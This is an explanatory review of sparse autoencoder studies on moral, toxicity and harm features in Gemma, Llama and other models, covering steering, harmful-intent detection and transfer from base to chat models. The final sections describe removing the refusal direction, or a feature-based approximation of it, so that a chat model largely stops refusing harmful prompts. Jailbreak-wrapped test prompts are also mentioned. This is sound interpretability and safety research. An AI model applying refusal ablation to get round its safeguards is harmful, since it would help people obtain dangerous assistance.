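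where $\bar{r}$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer and $\rho$ runs from −0.2 to 0.2. At the strongest setting, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activity it changes. For comparison, the researchers also steered with the concept vector itself in place of $u$.

The questionnaire, MFQ-2, has items for each foundation, with answers from 1 to 5. An item's score is the average of the five answers, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the probabilities for 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 3.5. This scoring shows small shifts even when the most likely answer stays the same. The researchers measured each foundation's score at seven values of $\rho$ and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the size of the effect.

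The features had a steeper slope than the concept vector in 17 of 20 cases (five moral foundations in each of four models). In the Llama chat model, one unit of added length along the concept vector raised the care score by 0.239 points and the authority score by 0.041. With the features, the increases were 0.523 and 0.234. The researchers conclude that the features cause changes in moral answers and recover signals that the concept vector averages away.

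Steering the Llama chat model with features also lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, by up to 3.45 percentage points. Steering with the concept vector lowered it by at most 0.6 points over the same range. Some of the features' larger effect on the questionnaire may therefore come from a general disturbance of the model's answers. This explanation is weaker for the other three models, where steering with features lowered accuracy by no more than about 1.5 points.

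The two MMLU results are also not quite comparable. Without any steering, the Llama chat model scored 62.9% in one test and 65.2% in the other, so the tests must have differed in some other way.

### Circular selection and a missing control

The researchers chose the features for their similarity to the concept vector, so steering with the features partly repeats the experiment with the vector. The combined features could be close to the vector even if each one is a poor match. If ten directions are at right angles and each has a similarity of $c$ to the vector, their sum has a similarity of $\sqrt{10}\,c$, which is 0.63 when $c$ = 0.2. A successful result therefore doesn't show that the vector breaks down into ten meaningful parts, because ten meaningless directions with the same similarity would also add up to something close to it.

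The experiment also doesn't test any feature alone. Suppose the top ten features for care at some layer included one for suffering, one for hospitals and eight with no clear meaning. Steering with their sum could raise the care score even if the suffering feature contributed nothing. So the labels in the table and the effects on the questionnaire are separate findings, and they support each other less than it might seem.

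The choice of layer is another problem. Yu and colleagues tried every available layer and reported the one where the questionnaire score rose most steeply, provided a straight line fitted well. Some random directions would pass this test too. If a random direction were equally likely to raise or lower the score at each of seven layers, independently, the chance of at least one rise would be 1 − 1/2⁷, or more than 99%. Real layers aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but a positive slope at the best layer is still weak evidence. The straight-line requirement may exclude few random directions, since small changes to a model's activity often have roughly proportional effects. Choosing the layer on half of the questionnaire and measuring the effect on the other half would remove part of this bias.

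The most useful control would be to steer with random directions of the same length, choosing the layer by the same rule. The study reports a random baseline for the similarity of features to the vectors but none for steering, so it is hard to say whether a slope of 0.523 is large. Sums of ten features drawn at random from the same dictionary would be an even better comparison, because decoder directions may have stronger effects than other directions regardless of what they represent. The case for a moral effect would be strong if random features moved the care score by 0.02, but the matched features would look unimpressive if random ones moved it by 0.4.

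Steering might also change how the model uses the scale. A direction that made high numbers more likely would raise the score for every foundation, but the main results include only the score for the foundation that steering was meant to change.

Some evidence goes against such a simple explanation. Yu and colleagues also steered 14 models along a vector running from authority to care, then gave them a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. The theory predicts that concern for others' welfare will rise while tradition and conformity fall. Of 84 results, 64 (76%) went in the predicted direction, including all six for each version of Llama 3.1 8B. A general preference for high numbers couldn't produce this pattern, because the scoring subtracts the model's average answer.

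However, the 76% overstates the agreement because two of the six outcomes are combinations that include the other four, and subtracting the average means that some values must fall whenever others rise. Steering towards care should also have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did so, and neither version of Llama 3.1 8B was among them. This experiment used concept vectors, so even a clean result would have been only indirect evidence about the features.

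Selection is a weaker explanation for why the features beat the concept vector. The vector could be tried at all 32 layers of Llama and the features at only seven, which should have favoured the vector. The feature directions probably do have something the vector lacks, but the missing control is needed to tell whether that is a cleaner moral signal or just a larger effect on the output in general.

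### Moral content or the word "morally"

Another way to test a moral feature is to change one property of the text at a time. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Liuwen Yu and Magnini, 2026) discusses a prompt about stealing medicine for a dying child that stops at the word "morally", before the verdict. The prompt concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on what someone did, and includes the word "morally". A feature that separates such prompts from neutral ones could be responding to any of these three properties.

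Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases to separate these explanations. The two phrases in a pair differ by one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard. The standard is moral in 80 pairs, and in 107 it is prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. The remaining 40 pairs don't concern anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the set includes only pairs on which they largely agreed. Each pair appears both with and without "morally" at the end.

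Before using these pairs, the researchers had located features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones in 14 dictionaries. One was the Llama Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the rest were their own, for smaller Llama models and Qwen. These features responded mostly to the prompt's last word, "morally" or "ethically", and much less to what the phrase was about. In 12 of the 14 dictionaries, more features separated moral pairs from the other judgements than separated one non-moral standard from another. Without the word "morally", this was true of only three dictionaries.

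This result is a reason for caution about the catalogue's ethics features, which mostly promote forms of "moral" and "ethical". It applies less directly to the moral foundations study, whose scenarios describe behaviour without asking for a moral verdict. But another finding may help explain why so many of that study's features concern topics. Liga and colleagues also examined attention heads, the units that carry out a layer's attention step, and found that the heads that shift a moral answer had about the same share of the effect when the model judged rudeness or imprudence. If the model uses one mechanism to judge all these kinds of conduct, subtracting convention breaches from moral scenarios would remove much of the judgement. The remaining differences would be in subject matter, and features for institutions, illness and childhood would naturally match them.

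The models represent which standard is at stake, and this has some effect on their answers. In seven of eight models, removing the direction for the moral category weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%. So a feature that represents morality as a topic could still slightly influence a verdict.

For the attention heads, the researchers also ran a type of control that the steering study lacks. On scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements, removing the ten heads they had located took away 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. This shows that the located heads matter, even though they aren't specifically moral.

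### Features active on "your values"

In an earlier experiment, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered single features in Gemma and Llama chat models without starting from any moral concept (*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*). They used SAELens dictionaries for layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B chat model and layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. They prompted each model to answer according to "your values" and picked the 25 features most active on those two words. They then multiplied the strength of one feature at a time by 100 while the model answered yes-or-no questions.

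The questions came from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires. Kang and colleagues used 17 of its scales, each with more than 20 questions. They scored each answer +1 if it agreed with the value, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if it was unclear. The model answered in 125 invented roles that differed in details such as job and personality. They used 100 roles to estimate each feature's effects and the other 25 to check those estimates on different questions.

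Steering with a single feature changed an average of about four of the 17 values in each model, while giving the model a role changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. The researchers conclude that features allow more precise steering than role descriptions. However, features could also have changed fewer values because the steering was weaker, and the two interventions had no common measure of strength.

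They also report that the effects carried over to the new roles and questions. For each feature and value, they recorded the share of roles in which the value rose, fell or stayed the same, and used cosine similarity to compare these shares between the first set of roles and the second. Most similarities were above 0.8. This measure is too lenient, because it is high whenever a value stays the same in most roles of both sets. If a feature raised a value in 10% of the first roles and lowered it in 10% of the second, with no change in the rest, the similarity would still be 0.99. Since most features did not change most values, many of the high similarities may reflect a shared lack of change.

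There is little sign that the hundredfold increase damaged the answers. The models gave a short explanation before each answer, and the share of explanations that contradicted the answer rose only from 18% to 20% in Gemma and stayed at 15% in Llama. When a feature changed a model's position on a value, about one change in five went against the main direction, so the effects were not just noise on individual questions.

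The experiment provides limited evidence about moral features. The 17 values include achievement, religion and breadth of interest. Empathy and understanding come closest to care, and there is no scale for fairness or cruelty. Kang and colleagues don't label the features, so a feature that raises empathy might represent kindness, a chatty style or a tendency to agree. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen features. Any feature might shift about four values when made 100 times stronger, whether or not it is active on the words "your values".

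## Tests of harm features as detectors of harmful text

A values questionnaire has no correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether steering a model's score up or down reveals a moral feature. Detection is easier to evaluate because researchers can check whether a feature separates prompts that people have labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. If a dictionary has isolated harm, a classifier built on one or a few of its features should recognise harmful text, including kinds the classifier was not trained on.

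### How the test works

The usual standard of comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. It multiplies each number in the activity $x$ by a learned weight and adds up the results. A dictionary probe does the same with the strengths $f_i(x)$ of a small set $S$ of features:

$$s_{\text{linear}}(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{\text{dictionary}}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + b.$$

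Researchers often fill $S$ with the features whose average strength differs most between the harmful and harmless training examples. The linear probe has thousands of weights, so it should fit the training examples more easily than the dictionary probe. Researchers hope that the dictionary probe, which uses only a few meaningful features, will be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data.

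Suppose a feature has strengths of 9, 7, 3 and 0.5 on four harmful prompts, and 5, 1, 0 and 0 on four harmless ones. A detector that flags everything above 4 classifies five of the eight correctly, an accuracy of 62.5%. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises this to six, or 75%. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81.

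Out-of-distribution testing uses examples from a different source than the training data. If people start hiding harmful requests inside stories, the strengths on the four harmful prompts might fall to 6, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which would lower the AUC to 11/16, or 0.69. A drop like this suggests the feature was partly tracking the wording of the first set of requests.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

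Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on the Gemma 2 9B chat model in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The probes had to recognise prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The label depends only on the request, so a jailbreak prompt counts as harmful even if the model complies.

The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution set of 3,850 examples used harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that sound toxic, and internal chat data. To make both sets harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a character, and put some harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution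 set used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as finding synonyms for the key words. A detector that responds only to words like "bomb" should do badly on these rewritten prompts.

The linear probe was almost perfect at layer 20, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Single features were much worse and could not separate the training examples. Between five and 20 features were enough to do nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but these small groups did distinctly worse on new kinds. The researchers had predicted that a few features would generalise better than a probe with thousands of weights.

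The features may have performed worse than the linear probe because Google had trained its original dictionaries for this chat model on web documents instead of conversations. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained new dictionaries entirely on chat data, including the model's own replies, and separately continued training existing dictionaries on such data. Both methods improved detection by similar amounts. The best single feature came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall the chat data closed only about half the gap. Neither adding the harmful prompts to the dictionary's training data nor resetting some features so they could learn something new made a significant difference.

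The researchers also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction, which contains the contributions of all the active features. On in-distribution prompts, this probe was less than 0.003 worse than the one trained on the original activity. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 worse with the original dictionary and 0.039 worse with one trained further on chat data. Some information about harmful intent must be in the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, because the probe had access to all the active features and choosing too few can't explain the gap.

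Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest of the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones, in which case there is no reason to expect a small group of features to track the real ones instead. They suspect a mixture, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

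The study was a little unfair to the dictionaries because its final results didn't reflect their help in finding a flaw in the data. Early on, a feature for question marks appeared to be one of the best at separating the two sources, since only the harmless examples contained questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the dictionary they might have missed the problem, and the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on it.

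The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It said the probing results alone would not have justified this, and also cited other groups' failures in steering and in removing knowledge from models. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, and its chat dictionaries follow the recipe that Smith and colleagues recommend. Repeating the harmful-intent test on them would show whether wider dictionaries and Matryoshka training close more of the gap.

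### Moral judgements and hate speech among 113 tasks

Results for harmful intent may not hold for other concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. Several concern morality or harm, including tasks from the ETHICS benchmark and from collections of toxic chat messages and hate speech. The researchers used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B.

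The comparison imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. It measured whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved results on held-out test data. With plenty of training examples, this procedure selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. Dictionary probes also brought no average improvement when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. The Llama results were similar, apart from a few tasks on which the dictionary probe did unusually well.

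These tests used only the activations on the last token, which may not reflect an insult in the middle of a message. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Dictionary probes then beat a last-token linear probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers built a better linear probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes the same pattern, in which promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

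Two of the 60 tasks show what this means for moral concepts:

| Task | Last-token linear probe (AUC) | Best of six dictionary probes (AUC) | Linear probe that weights tokens (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Everyday moral judgements from ETHICS | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 |

For hate speech, features appear to be the better detectors if only the first two columns are compared. The dictionary column also favors the features, since it reports the best of six versions, chosen after the results were known. Still, 0.788 is well above chance, so the features carry information about hate speech.

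The dictionary probes in the table use 128 features each, so they provide little evidence of how well a single feature performs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for fewer features on the 113 tasks, using its own dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one configuration, the average AUC was 0.791 with one feature and 0.859 with five. These averages cover all the tasks, most of which are unrelated to harm.

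Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data in eight tasks, and linear probes mostly performed better on the changed data. The clearest failure involved a feature for the phrase "living room", whose AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on their French translations because it was completely inactive on the French phrase. Gemma's general cruelty feature promotes words in several languages, but it might likewise be inactive on a French account of torture.

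### Toxicity in five languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested toxicity detection across languages and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and for the base and chat versions of the 9B model. For each text, they summed each feature's activation over all tokens and counted the feature as on if the total exceeded 1. They then trained a classifier on all the features.

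They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the eight-prompt example with a threshold of 4, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.57. F1 for the harmless class is 0.67. Gallifant and colleagues average the two F1 scores, which gives 0.62 here.

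Their paper reports that features outperform the model's ordinary activity, with F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 against 0.80–0.85 in one comparison. In its detailed table for toxicity, the two look nearly equal. At layer 20, features scored 0.794 and ordinary activity 0.792 in the 9B base model, and 0.784 and 0.770 in the chat model. At layer 9, ordinary activity was slightly ahead in both models. The features also had an advantage because they came from every token, while the ordinary activity came only from the last one.

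The table gives the 9B base model's F1 for each language when the classifier is trained on that language or only on English. The last column shows roughly how many of the 20 most important features for English are also in the other language's top 20, calculated from the paper's overlap scores.

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Shared top features |
|---|---|---|---|
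| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 8 of 20 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 7 of 20 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 4 of 20 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 2 of 20 |

Detection transfers best to the languages that share the most features with English. Four languages are too few to prove a connection, but the pattern fits the "living room" result. If the dictionary had a single feature for toxicity in all languages, that feature should have been near the top of every list, and a classifier trained on English should have worked much better on Chinese than it did. The chat model's transfer scores were only slightly higher, at 0.599 for Chinese and 0.903 for Russian.

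This study is also weaker evidence for a single harm feature than its scores suggest. A classifier with access to at least 16,000 features can detect toxicity by combining features for insults, slurs and threats, even if no single feature represents toxicity. However, a version with only ten features reached 0.74 at layer 20 of the chat model, so a small group captures much of the signal.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that recording features only as on or off, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, made detection worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two studies need not contradict each other, because they also differ in the features they select, their classifiers and their baselines. The most useful missing comparison for someone choosing a toxicity detector is between Gallifant and colleagues' classifier and a linear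 probe that can use every token.

### Why a real feature can be a weak detector

A poor detection score shows that a feature doesn't match a set of human labels, but the feature may still represent something the model uses. One reader of the DeepMind study illustrated this in an online discussion with an invented concept, "schmarmful intent", which overlaps heavily with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it but isn't identical. A feature for schmarmful intent would look like a slightly faulty harm detector, even though it would be a better guide to the model's behavior than a feature that matched the labels exactly.

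For example, suppose a model has a feature for requests that could injure someone, and a benchmark also counts software piracy as harmful. If piracy makes up 20% of the harmful prompts, and the feature is inactive on those and on all the harmless prompts, its AUC is at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Even if the feature detected every dangerous request, it would score below a linear probe, which can learn from the labels to detect both injury and piracy.

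A feature can score poorly because the test labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard set of sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences like "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the set labels as grammatical. When three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences by vote, 25% of the labels changed. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, and much more accurate than a linear probe. People probably disagree about harm at least as much as about grammar, so some harm features may also score poorly because of wrong labels.

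Marks objects more generally that even a perfect dictionary might not produce small probes that generalise better than linear ones, because that depends on whether the human category is a simple combination of the model's concepts. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks. They had a language model rank features by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones, which raised out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and lowered it on the third.

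In the same discussion, one of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against dictionaries if linear probes succeed where the dictionaries fail. This is fair as a judgement about usefulness. A better test of whether the feature is real would be how well it predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model refuses.

### Why a good detector can depend on surface cues

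A high score can be just as misleading. The question-mark feature had nothing to do with harm, yet it separated harmful from harmless prompts well until the researchers corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem when classifying text as AI-written or human-written. One feature had an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space.

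For harm features, vocabulary is a more likely shortcut than punctuation. A theft feature that responds only to the noun "theft" would still do well on a test that compares burglary reports with recipes. The rewritten prompts in the DeepMind study are a good model for a stricter test because they put harmful words in innocent requests. A test should also include harmful requests without such words, such as "How do I get my grandmother to sign the house over without reading the papers?" Linear probes need the same checks, since they can also learn surface cues.

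### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues think the tests behind these negative results put dictionaries to the wrong use. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), they distinguish acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, from discovering concepts nobody had specified. Linear probes have a natural advantage on known concepts because they can be trained on labelled examples, which don't exist when nobody knows what to look for. One use they propose for dictionaries is finding unexpected concepts that bias a model's decisions, which would be valuable for fairness research.

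The question-mark feature is a small example of such a discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a linear probe can sometimes reveal the same kind of problem. They ran their probe for AI-written text over about 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it was most active on punctuation. A dictionary still has practical advantages, because it breaks the difference between two sets of text into many parts, whereas a probe gives a single direction, and because Neuronpedia already has labels for many of the parts.

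Marks sees another use when the concept is known but no labelled data isolate it. His example is a classifier that relies on a person's gender when it shouldn't. Someone could identify the gender features by reading the examples that activate them, and remove those features without collecting labels for gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in that case, which makes the result less impressive.

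A linear probe is therefore the better starting point for flagging cruelty or fraud in Gemma or Llama, provided one can label a few hundred examples. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for questions that a single probe can't answer, such as whether the model groups cruelty to animals with cruelty to people, or which features become active when it treats two similar job applicants differently.

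## Whether base-model dictionaries work on chat models

Questions about how a model responds to harmful or unfair requests usually concern chat models, but most of the open dictionaries were trained on base models. Llama Scope has no chat version, and Gemma Scope covers three layers of one chat model. Researchers therefore often apply the base dictionary to the chat model's activations, which works only if chat training leaves the model's feature directions mostly unchanged. OpenAI used this method with GPT-4o, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

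### How researchers measure transfer

To test a dictionary, researchers run the chat model on some text, replace its activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue. They then record the fraction of variance unexplained, which measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations, and the rise in prediction loss, which measures how much the replacement worsens the model's predictions. The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

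The small dictionary for theft, money and fraud can show both. On the token about a pension scam, the base model's activity was (2.0, 2.5), which the dictionary rebuilt with a squared error of 0.01. Suppose chat training moves the activity to (2.1, 2.0). The scores for theft (2.1) and money (2.0) are below their thresholds, so only fraud is active, at 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.86. The reconstruction is (1.716, 2.288), with a squared error of 0.384² + 0.288² = 0.23. If these errors were typical, and guessing the average activity gave a squared error of 2, the unexplained variance would rise from 0.5% to 11.5%.

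Suppose the chat model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.50 with its own activity and 0.45 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces it. The loss rises by about 0.11, from 0.69 to 0.80. Some researchers also report the share of loss recovered, which compares this rise with the rise from setting the whole activity to zero. If zeroing lowers the probability to 0.0001, the reconstruction recovers 98.8% of the loss. It would still recover 92% if it halved the probability to 0.25, so even a poor reconstruction can score high on this measure.

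The published variance figures for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope also use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly. Lieberum and colleagues divide the error by the error of guessing the average, while He and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the activity. For the chat token above, the first definition gives 11.5% unexplained variance and the second gives 2.7%.

### Pairs that transferred and one that did not

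In 2024, researchers trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first Gemma 2B, using web text and other documents from the Pile. They then applied each dictionary to the other version of the same model. The Mistral and Qwen dictionaries transferred well, but the Gemma ones failed. Lieberum and colleagues cite this experiment as the precedent for their own.

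The results for Mistral, at layer 16 with about 131,000 features, were as follows:

| Dictionary | Applied to | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |

The third row is the relevant case for most moral research. The base dictionary worsened the chat model's predictions only slightly more than the chat dictionary did, but it explained eight percentage points less of the variance while using more features. On the chat model's own replies to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.33 and the chat dictionary raised it by 0.30.

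These figures exclude tokens with exceptionally large activations, mainly the marker that begins a text and some line breaks. Such tokens make up less than 1% of the total, but with them included, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the chat model's variance. Training the dictionary on the chat model for another 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, which is little extra training compared with the original 800 million tokens.

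Base-model dictionaries may fail on the first Gemma 2B chat model because its weights differ from those of its base model far more than is usual. A separate group compared dictionaries on other fine-tuned versions and also found large losses for Gemma 2B and small ones for Mistral 7B. Some Gemma features still seemed to carry over, so a poor average doesn't show that a particular moral feature has stopped working.

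### The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope tests

Base-model dictionaries worked better on the chat model for Gemma 2 than for its predecessor. Lieberum and colleagues had the 9B chat model write 1,024 replies to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They then reconstructed the model's activations on those replies with both the base dictionaries and the ones they had trained on the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat ones did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger.

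To explain the difference, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, the loss would barely rise when the dictionary misses those new features. This is a concern for moral research because a feature for declining a request could be among them.

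On user prompts, replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes improved the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues note that chat training rewards good replies rather than accurate predictions of what a user will type. The loss on prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether the dictionary captures what the model represents about a harmful request. They also tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the size of the base model's, but this did not help.

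The chat dictionaries in this test are a fairly weak standard of comparison because, like the base ones, they were not trained on real conversations. A base dictionary that matches them may still miss a lot. The usual way of preparing training text may weaken the chat dictionaries further. According to *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), this method lets a chat model's attention leak between unrelated texts, which adds noise to the training. The paper reports a log-scaled reconstruction error of 0.65 when the data is processed in sequence instead, against 5.20 for the baseline.

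Zhengfu He and colleagues tested Llama Scope on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They tried both dictionary widths on the residual stream at all 32 layers and found no significant damage except at the last layer. At layer 15, the wide dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model, with the same number of active features. They warn against concluding that the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predicting conversations may be less sensitive to errors in the reconstructed activations.

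The Llama test shows that the chat model still works with the reconstruction in place, but it doesn't show how much better a dictionary trained on the chat model might do, because none was tested. The exception at the last layer may be more general. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern in Dream 7B, a model that generates text by diffusion, where base dictionaries transferred at five layers and failed only at the deepest.

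### Separating the text from the model

A dictionary trained on a base model may do worse on a chat model because the model has changed or because chat models usually process different text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested these two changes one at a time in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on six base models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SlimPajama, as Llama Scope did. They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations, and the chat model on conversations.

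Moving from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the paper adds them together. There was hardly any loss on the two Qwen 2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's base training data.

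Dictionaries trained on the chat models and on conversations did about 9% better than the base dictionaries, despite having a quarter as much training data. With equal data, the gap might be wider.

Galichin and colleagues argue that the near-identical activity of the two models is not the only reason transfer works. On 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth, the cosine similarity between the base and chat activity was below 0.9. The base dictionaries still reconstructed the chat activity on those tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two models. This result is modest because the researchers had picked tokens on which that difference was large, but it shows that a base dictionary can represent some of what chat training changed.

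### A concept that the averages missed

The group that tested Mistral also produced the best-known counterexample, using the 0.5B Qwen 1.5 chat model. It concerns the refusal direction, a concept vector computed by subtracting a chat model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction while the model runs largely stops it from refusing, so a dictionary meant to cover the model's moral behaviour should represent the direction well.

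The researchers trained two dictionaries on the same layer of the chat model, each with 32,768 features and each on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, with each document formatted as a user's message, and the other on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On ordinary conversations, the Pile dictionary looked only moderately worse. It recovered 95.1% of the loss and explained 75% of the variance, compared with 96.2% and 81% for the LMSYS dictionary.

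On the refusal direction the difference was dramatic. A single feature from the chat-trained dictionary approximated the direction about as well as 32 features from the web-trained one. The researchers read the passages that activated the most relevant features:

| Dictionary | What the leading features responded to |
|---|---|
| Conversations | the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
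| Conversations | the same, often with sexual content |
| Web text | the markers around messages, often at the end of a reply |
| Web text | line breaks, often in text about chemistry |

The web-trained dictionary had a harm feature that was active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in a request. Removing its direction was much less effective at stopping refusals than removing the best chat-trained feature. Removing that chat-trained feature worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

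The likely reason is that the web contains a lot of text about bombs but very few requests for help with making one. Training favours features that reduce the total error, and a feature for a concept that almost never appears can reduce it only a little. The training text also mattered more than which model supplied the activity. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

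Qwen 1.5 0.5B is very small, and the researchers trained only one dictionary of each kind. Relying on single dictionaries is a weakness because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting values, shared just 30% of their features. Luck could explain why the Pile dictionary lacks one particular feature. It is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since the base-model comparison used other dictionaries and also favoured conversations.

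The standard measures can miss such a failure because they average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 ends a harmful request, and the chat model would begin its refusal there with a probability of 0.9. If the reconstruction erases the refusal, this probability might fall to 0.045, which raises the loss on that token by 3. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the rise is 0.0003, too small to notice beside the average rise of 0.10 that the base dictionary caused in Mistral. The dictionary would therefore pass the transfer test even though it was useless for studying refusal.

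When applied to chat models, base-model dictionaries are probably most likely to miss moral features tied to the model's role in a conversation, such as recognising that a user wants help with a fraud. They should be less likely to miss features for theft or torture as topics, because web text contains many examples.

### Refusal in Gemma and Llama

Later work on Gemma and Llama supports a milder version of this result. Galichin and colleagues tested how well a few features could reconstruct the refusal direction in the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They took the features from their base-model dictionary whose activation rose most on harmful instructions, and combined them to match the direction as closely as possible. Eight features reached a cosine similarity of 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51. Sixty-four random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.17, so the features carry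 relevant information. However, the 64 features still leave out about three quarters of the direction's squared length.

When Galichin and colleagues removed this partial version from the chat model's activity, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts still fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true direction. When they added it on harmless prompts, the model refused about half of them. For comparison, they chose 64 features by the same rule from the base model's activity, and removing that combination lowered the safe share only to about 70%. The experiment shows that a base dictionary trained on web text can represent refusal, though with dozens of features instead of one.

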